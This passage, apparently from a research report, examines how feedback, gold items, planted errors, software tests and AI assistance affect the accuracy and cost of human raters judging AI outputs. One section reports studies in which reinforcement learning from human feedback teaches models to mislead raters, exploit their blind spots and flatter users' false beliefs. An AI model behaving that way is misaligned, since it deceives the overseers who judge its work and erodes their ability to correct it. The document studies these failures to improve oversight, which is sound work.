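Raters' calibration can also get worse when the model changes. If a new model makes subtler errors, raters will be less accurate, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results suggest that raters' confidence will fall much less than their accuracy. A better model may also produce fewer faulty answers, in which case raters who keep their old threshold for flagging an answer will flag too many good ones.

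None of the feedback experiments described earlier seems to have trained people on one model's outputs and then tested them on its successor's. In a fairly simple trial, two randomly chosen groups would judge the same outputs from an older model, and only one group would get feedback. Both groups would then judge new outputs from the older model and its replacement, without feedback. The feedback group's lead on the older model would show how much it had learned, and its lead on the newer model would show how much of that carried over. In the citation example, 5 of the 30 points would carry over, or 17%. Measuring the leads in d′ as well as accuracy would keep a change in threshold from being mistaken for a loss of skill.

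Some lessons should carry over to a new model better than others. When Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters which principles they had used, forecasts that relied on comparison with similar past events were more accurate than the rest. This is only an association, but the method works for questions that nobody has seen before. A rater could similarly ask how often a model's answers to a given kind of question have been wrong. The habit would carry over to a new model, though the rater would need new figures. Running the code or opening the source is also likely to stay useful longer than a feel for one model's style.

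### Is there a right time for a refresher?

The table lists the studies by how long after training they tested people. Only the engineering experiment gives even a rough estimate of how much of the gain people kept, and that estimate covers what they kept when the subject changed, not over time.

| Study | Time since training | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and Opel | Same session | No later test |
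| Babadimas and colleagues | Straight after feedback, on a new subject | Between none and about half |
| Kelly and Mandel | About 2 days | Unknown; better on ranges, worse on true-or-false questions |
| *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* | Up to 11 weeks | Unknown; modest benefit over the whole period |
| Chang and colleagues | Up to about 9 months | Unknown; trained group still ahead at the end |
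| Moore and colleagues | Up to about 9 months | Unknown; no fading detected |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff | 3 to 12 months | Unknown; trained group better calibrated than an untrained one |

There is no good evidence for any particular refresher interval. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to a refresher every month, every three months or never, and none of these studies did that. The exam-marking study compared one round of feedback with two, but it didn't compare different gaps between rounds. If anything, the calibration experiments are evidence against frequent repetition while the work stays the same, since sessions after the first added so little.

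It makes more sense to recheck raters' accuracy after a change of model or task than on fixed dates. After each change, the employer could give all raters 20 new gold items and pool the results, because 20 items are too few to measure one person's accuracy precisely. With 50 raters, that makes 1,000 judgements. If the judgements are independent and accuracy is around 65%, the margin of error on the difference between two such checks is about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more if raters differ a lot in how they respond to the change. A drop in average accuracy wouldn't prove that raters' skills had faded, because the new items may be harder than the old ones. But the errors would show which faults the raters were now missing, and the next round of feedback could concentrate on those.

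## What feedback can be given when nobody knows the right answer?

Human oversight matters most where answers are hard to check, which is also where employers have the fewest gold items. Debate experiments avoid the problem by using questions with known answers. When people have no known answers to check against, they can work hard at a task and not notice that they aren't improving. In a study by He and colleagues, 20 people wrote instructions for a language model that labelled the sentiment of tweets, and repeatedly revised them after seeing its labels. Over four or more rounds, only 9 of them made the model more accurate, measured against labels they assigned themselves at the end.

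An employer without an answer key can plant errors, ask an expert to decide, wait to see what happens, run a mechanical check such as a software test, or compare raters with one another. Each of these methods can teach raters something but can also mislead them.

### Planted errors at airports

Anyone who adds an error to an output knows that the output is faulty. Airports have long used this idea when screening X-ray images of baggage for weapons. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener immediately learns whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners would otherwise go without this feedback because real threats are rare.

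*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did one standard deviation better on planted images had about 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test. Screeners caught 79% of the smuggled items on average, and 1.46 times those odds corresponds to catching about 85%.

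The scores therefore measure a relevant skill, but they overstate it, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats than of the smuggled ones. Comparing screeners fairly also took many planted images. In the first half-year, real differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in scores once each screener had seen about 93 images. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, and ideally more than 90%, when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 90% took between 357 and 728 images in half a year, but the average screener saw 345.

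The number rose over the four years because most screeners came to catch nearly all the planted threats, which left little difference between screeners. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the stored images, but the data can't be used to separate the two explanations.

Planted errors also reveal only the mistake of missing an error. The airport's system recorded hits and misses but not false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. A company rating AI outputs would also need some outputs it knows are sound. These are harder to make than faulty ones because someone has to check the whole answer, while a single planted error is enough to make an answer faulty.

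### Planted errors in an AI's judgements

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors in a setting much closer to a rater's job. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They warned the participants that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

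The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising their own scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct.

The experiment did not test feedback, so it can't show whether the experts would have improved if told which errors they had missed. It does suggest that even people with relevant experience who know an AI can be wrong have plenty to learn.

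### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Airport images can look artificial, for instance when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on 600 images from a large airport. About one image in six had this alignment problem, but the researchers estimate that removing such problems would lower the airport's 88% detection rate by only about one point. Leaving out bags with little in them, which a real smuggler would probably avoid, made a much bigger difference of about 10 points.

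A planted error can look natural and still be too easy to find because of where it is. A false sentence is easier to find in a three-line answer than on the fourth page of a report.

Planted errors can also be too hard. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and check that an AI critic sometimes missed each one. These bugs were harder for people to find, and more severe on average, than bugs that raters had caught in ordinary work. But the bugs caught in ordinary work aren't a fair sample either, because they include only the ones somebody noticed.

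The contractors also wrote an explanation of each bug as they inserted it. Planting errors this way lets an employer show raters what was wrong as well as tell them they missed it.

Dong and colleagues' experiment shows how selection can distort a set of planted errors. They planted 34 errors but discarded 8 because the experts had no clear consensus or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made the remaining 26 fair to score, but it also removed an important kind of error. In one video, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. A planted error like that would probably have been discarded.

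How closely planted errors resemble real ones affects learning as well as measurement. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a rare T or O among similar shapes, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. Students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. But when all the extra targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other one. Planting only one kind of error in AI answers might likewise not help raters notice other kinds.

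Feedback may not have been the main cause of the improvement. In another experiment, with 81 students, the extra targets raised detection from 69% to 74% on average, and the gain was not significantly larger for students who got feedback on them. Becker and colleagues conclude that students searched better mainly because targets seemed less rare. The feedback group was more accurate overall, but it also led outside the block with the extra targets, so its lead may partly reflect differences between the two groups of students.

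Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because someone who misses a planted target won't otherwise know it was there. They also cite research that found threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that didn't. That comparison supports the system as a whole, but it can't show how much the feedback contributed.

### Expert adjudication and faulty gold

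An expert can judge unaltered outputs, including correct ones, and explain the verdict. But experts are expensive, which limits how many items an employer can send them, and they can be wrong. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked 84 AI responses where a person and an automated evaluator had disagreed about whether an attack on the model had worked. Without seeing either verdict, the reviewers changed 18 of the 84 human labels. The error rate among all the labels was presumably lower, since these were the disputed cases. But undisputed labels can be wrong too. McAleese and colleagues' AI critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

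Gold items with wrong answers lower the scores of good raters. Suppose each item has two possible answers, a rater is right with probability a, and the answer key is right with probability g. If their errors are independent, the rater's verdict matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

apparent accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × (1 − g)

If a rater is 90% accurate and 10% of the answer key is wrong, the rater's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A perfect rater would appear 90% accurate.

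Feedback on individual items suffers more than the overall score. The table shows how often a rater judged against the same key would be told "you were wrong" after a correct judgement.

| True accuracy | Apparent accuracy | Share of "you were wrong" messages that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 62% | 17% |
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

A weak rater can mostly trust these corrections, but half of those that the 90% rater receives are wrong. An employer who knows the key's error rate can correct the overall score by solving the formula for a: a = (apparent accuracy − (1 − g)) / (2g − 1). Correcting the individual messages requires finding the items that the key has wrong. Letting raters challenge the key would help, especially when several accurate raters object to the same item.

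If the rater and the answer key tend to make the same mistakes, the score overstates the rater's accuracy. A rater who is 90% accurate would score 100% against a key with exactly the same mistakes. Shared mistakes could easily occur if the person who writes the key has the same training as the raters or has seen the same AI's opinion.

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, one researcher set the answer key after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The experts' average error against this key fell by 0.14 points after they saw the AI's scores. It fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points against several keys based only on the experts' blind ratings. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest that future adjudicators should not see the AI's output.

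### Outcomes that arrive later

Sometimes later events show whether a rater was right, as when a program the rater approved crashes or a forecast that seemed reasonable turns out wrong. This feedback is based on real faults rather than invented ones, and no expert has to guess the answer. But it often arrives too late for raters to remember their reasoning, and it usually covers only some of their decisions.

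When an airport screener raises an alarm over a bag with no planted image, staff inspect the bag further, so they discover false alarms but may not discover threats that the screener missed. The reverse is often true for a rater of AI outputs. A company may release the answers that the rater approves and hear complaints about some of them, but nobody uses the answers that the rater rejects, so nobody discovers whether any were sound.

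User complaints reveal only some of a rater's mistakes. Suppose a rater approves 100 answers, 20 of which are faulty, and users report a quarter of the faults. The company learns of 5 mistakes, so the rater appears to be right 95% of the time instead of 80%. Users are also more likely to report a crash than a plausible error they believed. The company could get a fairer record by following up a random sample of approved and rejected answers, whether or not anyone has complained.

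### Mechanical checks

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. This takes seconds, so a rater can learn about a mistake while they still remember the program well. If the test is right, a failure proves that the program is faulty. Passing proves much less, because a fault may appear only with inputs that nobody tried.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked ten students experienced in programming to judge whether AI-written programs were correct (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). The students had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, whereas the benchmark that supplied the problems had an average of 34. The researchers then trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model wrote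 some faulty programs that passed every test the students wrote.

If an employer had used those simple tests to give feedback, students who approved the faulty programs would have heard that they were right. Raters can learn from a mechanical check only if it is more thorough than the checks they already make, and only about what it covers. An automatic link checker can catch a citation to an article that doesn't exist, but a rater still has to read a real one to find out whether it supports the claim.

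### Agreement with other raters

Comparing raters with one another needs no answer key, so it is tempting for employers who already collect several judgements of each item. It works well when most raters are right and their mistakes are unrelated, but it penalises raters who notice a fault that most others overlook.

In the earlier voting example, three colleagues each recognise a certain kind of fault 40% of the time, but a majority of them recognises it only 35% of the time. If an employer scores another rater against that majority, a rater who always catches the fault will be marked wrong 65% of the time, while one who never catches it will be marked wrong only 35% of the time. The first rater would have good reason to stop reporting the fault. Likewise, a thirteenth expert who had noticed the DNA error in the teaching video would have been outvoted twelve to one.

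Raters often share blind spots. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, different people's verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests one reason. Its participants tended to trust fluent, well-organised AI answers, often skimmed or looked for keywords, and had trouble detecting contradictions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that even a varied panel of evaluators may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing.

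Agreement can also rise because the same thing has influenced all the raters. Dong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses much the same scale as Cohen's kappa, and found that it rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after the experts had all seen the same AI's scores. The experts also became somewhat more accurate, but agreement could have risen even if they had all seen scores from a worse AI.

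Employers can still use disagreement to decide which items need a closer look. For example, they can tell a rater, "Three colleagues saw this differently, so please check the second paragraph." They can't accurately call the rater's judgement an error, though, because they don't know whether it was wrong.

### Questions of taste and value

Sometimes there is no right answer. Reasonable people can disagree about which of two poems is better, or how bluntly a chatbot should criticise someone's political views. If an employer scores such judgements by comparing them with the majority view, a rater's "accuracy" may only measure conformity. A rater from a religious minority might correctly report that a joke would offend people like them, and be marked wrong because most colleagues found it harmless. After enough of this feedback, raters may start predicting what others will say, and the employer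 will lose the range of opinion it hired them to provide.

One reply is that employers rarely want raters to judge by taste alone, and that clear guidelines make many of these judgements checkable. There is no agreed answer to whether an explanation is good, but raters can usually agree on whether it uses a technical term without defining it. Guidelines can also remove disagreements caused by raters imagining different readers. Dong and colleagues asked non-experts to score 32 videos twice, once for a middle-school pupil and once for a first-year university student. On average, they scored the suitability of the vocabulary 0.57 points higher for the university student. Two raters who pictured different students could disagree about a video without either being mistaken, and guidelines that specified the student would resolve the disagreement.

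The reply is right, but detailed criteria leave a lot unsettled. The 12 experts in the main experiment had a description of the intended learner and written criteria, but their agreement was only 0.38 before they saw the AI's scores. A guideline also reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Raters can apply a rule about political humour perfectly and still think it's a bad rule. Employers should therefore tell raters which rule a judgement broke, and keep that separate from any claim that the rater's opinion was wrong.

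An employer could show raters some of the remaining items again a few weeks later and tell them how often they gave the same verdict. This would reveal carelessness or fatigue without pushing anyone towards the majority. It can't detect a mistake that someone makes every time. A changed verdict also isn't always a bad sign, because people can refine their standards as they see more examples.

### When training exploits raters' blind spots

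If developers train a model to produce answers raters approve of, the model may learn to avoid the errors raters notice and keep making the ones they miss. The raters' earlier track records will then overstate how accurately they judge the model's new answers, even if their skills haven't changed.

For example, suppose that a model gives 80 sound answers in every 100, 10 with an obvious fault and 10 with a hidden one. Raters approve all the sound answers, 20% of those with obvious faults and 80% of those with hidden faults, so they miss half of all faults. The approved answers consist of 80 sound ones, 2 with obvious faults and 8 with hidden faults. If the developer trains the model to produce answers in those proportions, the share of faulty answers will fall from 20% to 11%. But raters will now miss 68% of the faults:

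(2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.68

Raters would still catch half the faults in the old gold items. Their overall accuracy would be 92% on the new model's answers, up from 90%, because there are fewer faults to miss. An employer who looked only at accuracy would therefore not see the problem.

Wen and colleagues reported a stronger effect in an early experiment with small models. Training the models made them more convincing but hardly more correct. In the programming task, the students' accuracy fell from 69% on programs written before the models were trained to 54% on programs written afterward, and they approved 48% of the faulty programs, up from 30%. In the two versions of a reading-comprehension task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by about 24 percentage points.

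These figures are probably too high. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reading task had cut the stories so short that most questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the stories, so it could reward persuasion but not correctness. When they repeated one version of the task with full stories, a newer model and other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming task, where they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut off. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

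Later work supports the general mechanism. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that training makes a model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs if such agreement is over-represented among the answers that the reward model scores highly. They also showed how a bias in raters' preferences can produce such a reward model. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback increased both the share of answers with top ratings and the amount of misleading language, such as empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

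An employer can't fully solve this by making new gold items from faults that ordinary raters have caught in the latest model's answers, because the set would never include faults that all the raters miss. Finding those faults takes a more thorough method than the raters use, such as experts working without a time limit, much larger sets of software tests, or AI critics whose findings people verify.

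## What does feedback cost, and when is it worth paying for?

Raters who judge gold items spend part of their time on questions that already have answers. If a share g of their judgements goes to gold items, only the remaining 1 − g produces new labels, so each useful judgement costs 1/(1 − g) times as much as it would without gold items. On DiagnosUs, the medical labelling app that Epping and colleagues studied, a third of the images were gold items, so each useful judgement cost 1.5 times as much.

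Most published shares of gold items are lower. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) describes a project that set aside 45 of every 385 items as gold, though it used them to reject careless work rather than to teach. Liu and colleagues at Imperial College London and Meta ran an experiment on preference labels in which 2 of the 9 questions were gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes a face-labelling task in which gold items became rarer as workers gained experience.

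| Project | Gold share | Cost of each useful judgement |
|---|---|---|
| DiagnosUs medical images | 33% | 1.50 times |
| Preference labels | 22% | 1.29 times |
| CrowdFlower product searches | 20% | 1.25 times |
| Wikidata sources | 12% | 1.13 times |
| Face labelling, first 100 tasks | 11% | 1.12 times |

The dollar cost depends on pay. The face-labelling workers earned an average of $10.44 an hour, so a 20% gold share would cost about $2 an hour. For the debate judges Khan and colleagues hired at $35 an hour, it would cost $7. DiagnosUs pays prizes, which came to $125 per contest, so adding gold items means it gets fewer new labels for the same money.

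### The other costs

Somebody also has to produce the gold answers. According to *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), employers usually make them by hand, and if ordinary workers supply them instead, each item needs several workers because any one might be wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind fact-checking study in which three specially trained raters judged each sentence and the majority verdict became the gold answer.

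Raters then need paid time to read the feedback. If c is the pay for one judgement, f is the pay for reading the feedback on one gold item, and a is the cost of making a gold answer divided by the number of raters who see it, then:

cost per useful judgement = (c + g × (f + a)) / (1 − g)

To illustrate, suppose a judgement costs $1, reading feedback costs $0.20, and a gold answer costs $6 to make. If 30 raters see each gold answer, making it adds $0.20 per rater. With a 20% gold share, each useful judgement then costs (1 + 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.8, or $1.35. Reusing gold items keeps this cost down. If the employer has to replace each item after only three raters have seen it, the cost rises to $1.80.

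Gold items may need replacing if feedback helps workers recognise them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch contains only a few gold items, workers can jointly identify them and take extra care over them. Feedback makes this easier because it tells workers which items were gold, and third-party plug-ins may then help other workers recognise those items in advance.

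Feedback may also reduce the variety of raters' work, as it seemed to do at IBM. If everyone learns from the same answer key, their mistakes may become more alike, which would make a second opinion less useful.

### How many gold items are enough?

The square-root rule of Liu, Steyvers and Ihler for correcting workers' biases comes from a simple model, in which the average squared error of the final estimates is proportional to:

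(1 + 1/k) / (L − k)

Here L is the number of questions per worker and k is the number of gold items among them. With 100 questions, the error is lowest at about 9 gold items. Using 33 would raise the error by 26%, because workers would have less time for the real questions.

An employer needs even fewer gold items if it estimates workers' biases and the unknown answers together, since each worker's answers then help to reveal the others' biases. With 2,500 workers and 2,500 questions, 2 gold items per worker would be enough. But this method works badly if the statistical model is wrong. Neither result covers how many items it takes to teach someone.

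The face-labelling experiment offers some evidence about teaching, although its workers drew boxes around all the faces in photographs and did not judge AI outputs. Quality declined over time among workers who saw all their gold items at the start. It held steady among those who kept getting gold items, even when the intervals grew longer (the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th and 13th tasks, and so on) until only one task in 20 was gold. Tapering could therefore save money without losing the benefit. However, many workers left after a few tasks, so the steady quality may be partly due to who stayed.

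The same experiment compared feedback with other ways of spending the same average pay of about $0.04 per box. The score, from 0 to 100, measured how much the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones, with a missed face counting as 0. Workers without feedback averaged 73.7, and those who got feedback on one task in five averaged 75.5. Paying in proportion to the number of faces gave 69.1, and paying mostly through bonuses gave 59.5. Splitting each photograph between several workers didn't help either.

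The gain from feedback was small, and less certain than the reported p-values suggest, because the tests treated every submitted photograph as independent even though only 24 workers produced all the work in the group without feedback. A later version reached 79.3, but it also added a running score, bonuses and the threat of exclusion, so its result can't be attributed to feedback alone. Workers weren't slower with feedback, averaging 168 seconds per task compared with 183 without it, but these times may leave out the time spent reading the feedback, which appeared after they submitted their boxes.

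### One trained rater or thirteen untrained ones?

An employer could spend the same money on more raters and take a majority vote. In the experiment by Milička and colleagues on telling AI-written Czech from human writing, people were right 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.4% without. If raters' errors were independent, the chance that a majority of 13 untrained raters is right would be the chance that at least 7 of them are:

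P = Σ (from k = 7 to 13) of C(13, k) × 0.554^k × 0.446^(13 − k) = 65.5%

C(13, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 13. Eleven raters would reach only 64.3%, so it takes 13 to match one rater who gets feedback. At $1 a judgement, the 13 raters would cost $13 per item. The rater with feedback would cost $1.35 in the earlier example, or $1.70 with a one-third gold share.

This comparison favors feedback in one way. Participants in the Czech experiment got feedback on every pair, so they did no useful work, and nobody knows how accurate they would have been with feedback on only a fifth or a third of the pairs.

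In another way, it overstates the accuracy of majority voting, because raters' errors aren't independent. Many of the Czech participants believed that the more readable text was the human one. Suppose that each untrained rater is right 70% of the time on 60% of pairs, but only 33.5% of the time on the other 40%, where the shared belief misleads them. Their average accuracy is still 55.4%. But a majority of 13 would be right on about 94% of the easier pairs and 11% of the misleading ones, or 60% overall. As with the blood cells, adding more raters would make the majority wrong more often on the misleading pairs, so no number of untrained raters would match the one with feedback.

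Real fact-checkers also make some of the same errors as each other. In the Google DeepMind study, individual experienced raters were right 82.7% of the time. Three independent raters with that accuracy would reach 92% by majority vote, but the actual majority verdicts, which combined an average of 3.6 ratings, were right only 85.8% of the time.

Employers who already collect several judgements of each item may be able to drop some of them and spend the savings on feedback. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts when a worker will disagree with the eventual majority and cancels that judgement before the worker makes it. In simulations using records from two image-labelling projects, the system cancelled over 35% of the judgements and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. But it could also cancel the judgement of the only rater who would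 have noticed a fault.

### When does feedback break even?

A fairer comparison uses a better rater and a cheaper way to get second opinions. Suppose a rater is 65% accurate and continuing feedback adds $0.35 to the cost of each useful judgement, as in the example above. Instead of paying for feedback, the employer could ask a second rater about some items, and a third only when the first two disagree. If errors are independent, the first two raters will disagree 45.5% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), so the extra opinions will cost an average of $1.46 for each of those items.

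The earlier formula for three raters, p(1 − p)(2p − 1), gives a gain of 6.8 points on items that get extra opinions. But $0.35 per item pays for extra opinions on only 24% of items, so overall accuracy rises by 1.6 points. Continuing feedback is the better use of the money if it raises accuracy by more than that. If raters share errors, extra opinions help less, so the threshold is lower. Feedback raised accuracy by far more than 1.6 points in the Czech experiment, but the experiments with AI-generated images found no detectable gain.

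If a lesson lasts, a single round of training costs much less than continuing feedback. The number of extra correct judgements it produces depends on how quickly the gain fades:

extra correct judgements = n × G × (1 − k^T) / (1 − k)

Here n is the number of judgements a rater makes each month, G is the initial gain in accuracy, k is the share of the gain that remains from one month to the next, and T is the number of months. If the gain doesn't fade, the total is n × G × T. Suppose training takes 20 gold items at $1.40 each, or $28 in all, and raises the accuracy of a rater who makes 400 judgements a month by 5 points.

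| Share of gain kept each month | Extra correct judgements in six months | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | $0.23 |
| 50% | 39 | $0.71 |
| None after the first month | 20 | $1.40 |

The last row could describe a lesson that becomes useless when a new AI model arrives. Even then, training is much cheaper than extra opinions, which cost about $21 for each additional correct judgement. Training would be the worse choice only if the rater left within about 26 judgements. Many crowd workers leave that early, but a contractor on a long project probably won't.

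So for raters who stay, whether the gain from feedback fades matters less than whether there is a gain at all. An employer can test for a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% with about 1,370 independent judgements of gold items from raters who got feedback and as many from raters who didn't. At these prices the test would cost about $3,300, or more if some raters are much better than others. If feedback does raise accuracy by 5 points, 100 raters would make about 2,000 more correct judgements in the first month.

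These figures don't show how much a correct judgement is worth. One wrong preference label among thousands may hardly affect a model, so even $0.71 could be too much to pay to prevent it. Preventing a rater from approving dangerous medical advice could be worth far more than $21.

### Choosing better raters

An employer can also use gold items to decide whom to hire. If raters' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of s points, keeping the better half of the candidates on a test raises average accuracy by roughly:

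gain = 0.8 × √r × s

As before, r is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences in skill. With s = 10 and a 20-item test, r is about 0.5 and the gain is 5.6 points. The employer has to test two candidates for each one hired, which takes 40 judgements. With no feedback to read, each judgement costs $1.20, for a total of $48. That is more than the $28 for training, but the gain from testing doesn't depend on anyone learning. Testing achieves little if candidates differ little in skill.

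Even two test questions can help identify more accurate annotators. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 45 annotators chose the safer of two AI answers to each of nine questions, two of which were gold items that looked like the rest. Those who got both gold items right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven questions, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. Another 45 annotators saw gold items with an obvious instruction added, such as to select the second answer. In that group, those who passed were 90.3% accurate and those who failed were 83.3% accurate, a smaller gap. The other questions also had fairly clear answers, so the test may be worse at finding people who can handle difficult cases.

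An employer can combine selection and feedback, but can't use the same gold items for both on the same people, because feedback reveals the answers. Selection can also narrow the range of opinion among raters. In its early work on summaries, OpenAI found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with its researchers did not improve the reward model.

### Paying for accuracy

Liu and colleagues mainly studied pay. In their mathematical model, a company can't see how carefully an annotator works, so it pays a basic wage plus a bonus for passing a test on gold items. If the annotator's effort were fixed, a longer test would quickly make the company's decisions almost error-free. But an annotator who knows the test is accurate can reduce their effort until they are only just good enough to pass.

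As a result, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks only in proportion to:

1 / √(n × log n)

Increasing the number of gold items from 25 to 100 would cut the loss by a little more than half. This result depends on the assumption that annotators weigh money against effort in a consistent way and dislike risk. The experiment supports using gold items to identify careful annotators, but it didn't test whether bonuses make annotators more careful or accurate, because everyone could earn one.

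The Google DeepMind study tested a bonus equal to hourly pay for raters who completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. On sentences that the AI system was unsure about, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). On sentences that the AI got wrong, accuracy rose more, from 61.4% to 67.1%, but that difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). These gains are too small to justify doubling someone's pay. In the face-labelling experiment, bonuses for doing well on gold items worked no better than warnings.

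A project can use the same gold items both to set bonuses and to give feedback. A bonus might persuade raters to open sources they would otherwise have ignored, and feedback could show them which sources to open. But bonuses also give raters a stronger reason to find out which items are gold and share the answers.

### Correcting how people use a rating scale

Some differences between raters come from how they use the scale, not from mistakes. When people score AI answers from 0 to 100, one person may rarely go below 60 while another uses the whole range. A developer who treats their scores as equivalent will train the reward model on the raters' scoring habits as well as the quality of the answers.

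Raj (2026) proposes a statistical correction in *PEBS*. It starts with a reward model's score for an answer, r, and fits a separate straight line for each rater to predict the score, s, that this rater would give:

s = α × r + β

The slope α describes how much the rater stretches or compresses the scale, and β is their baseline. Lines fitted to only a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each rater's slope towards the average:

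corrected slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is how much slopes really vary between raters, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's slope. If a rater's own slope is 12, the average is 8, and τ² and V are both 4, then ω is 0.5 and the corrected slope is 10. If extra ratings reduced V to 1, ω would be 0.8 and the corrected slope would be 11.2. The method corrects baselines in the same way.

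On PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, this reduced the typical prediction error for 1,394 raters by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3, compared with using one line for everybody. The reduction was similar, at 9.7%, for ratings of how harmful answers were. Much of the benefit comes from learning each person's baseline, since some of it remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores. The method only works if you know which ratings came from the same person, and it made predictions worse with some reward models.

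The reward model's accuracy at picking the answer people preferred stayed at 68.3% after the correction, because a straight line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher. If a rater gives the higher score to an answer with an invented citation, that answer will still score higher after the correction. The method therefore can't replace feedback that teaches raters to notice faults. It can replace feedback meant only to make everyone use the scale alike, and it is cheaper and needs no gold items. Employers who collect probabilities and have gold items can also recalibrate the combined judgements, as Epping and colleagues did. If feedback then changes how raters score, the employer has to fit either correction again.

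### Help from AI

Jain and colleagues tested whether people and an AI system could check facts better together than separately. They used 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini and recruited human raters through the site Prolific. The AI checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its valid verdicts agreed.

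The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was 60.5% accurate, compared with 71.3% for majority votes among people. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved individuals' overall accuracy, which rose from 67.3% to 73.3% when people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In a further round, majority votes by people who saw only the evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

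| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 difficult sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Practice may explain part of the last step, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably makes the combined system look slightly better than it is. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so people may now add less on this kind of sentence.

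In a later round, individual accuracy without AI help had risen to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, though the group of raters may also have changed. The AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Assistance and training may therefore partly replace each other. An employer who pays for both may not get the full benefit of each, and has reason to test the assistance again as raters improve.

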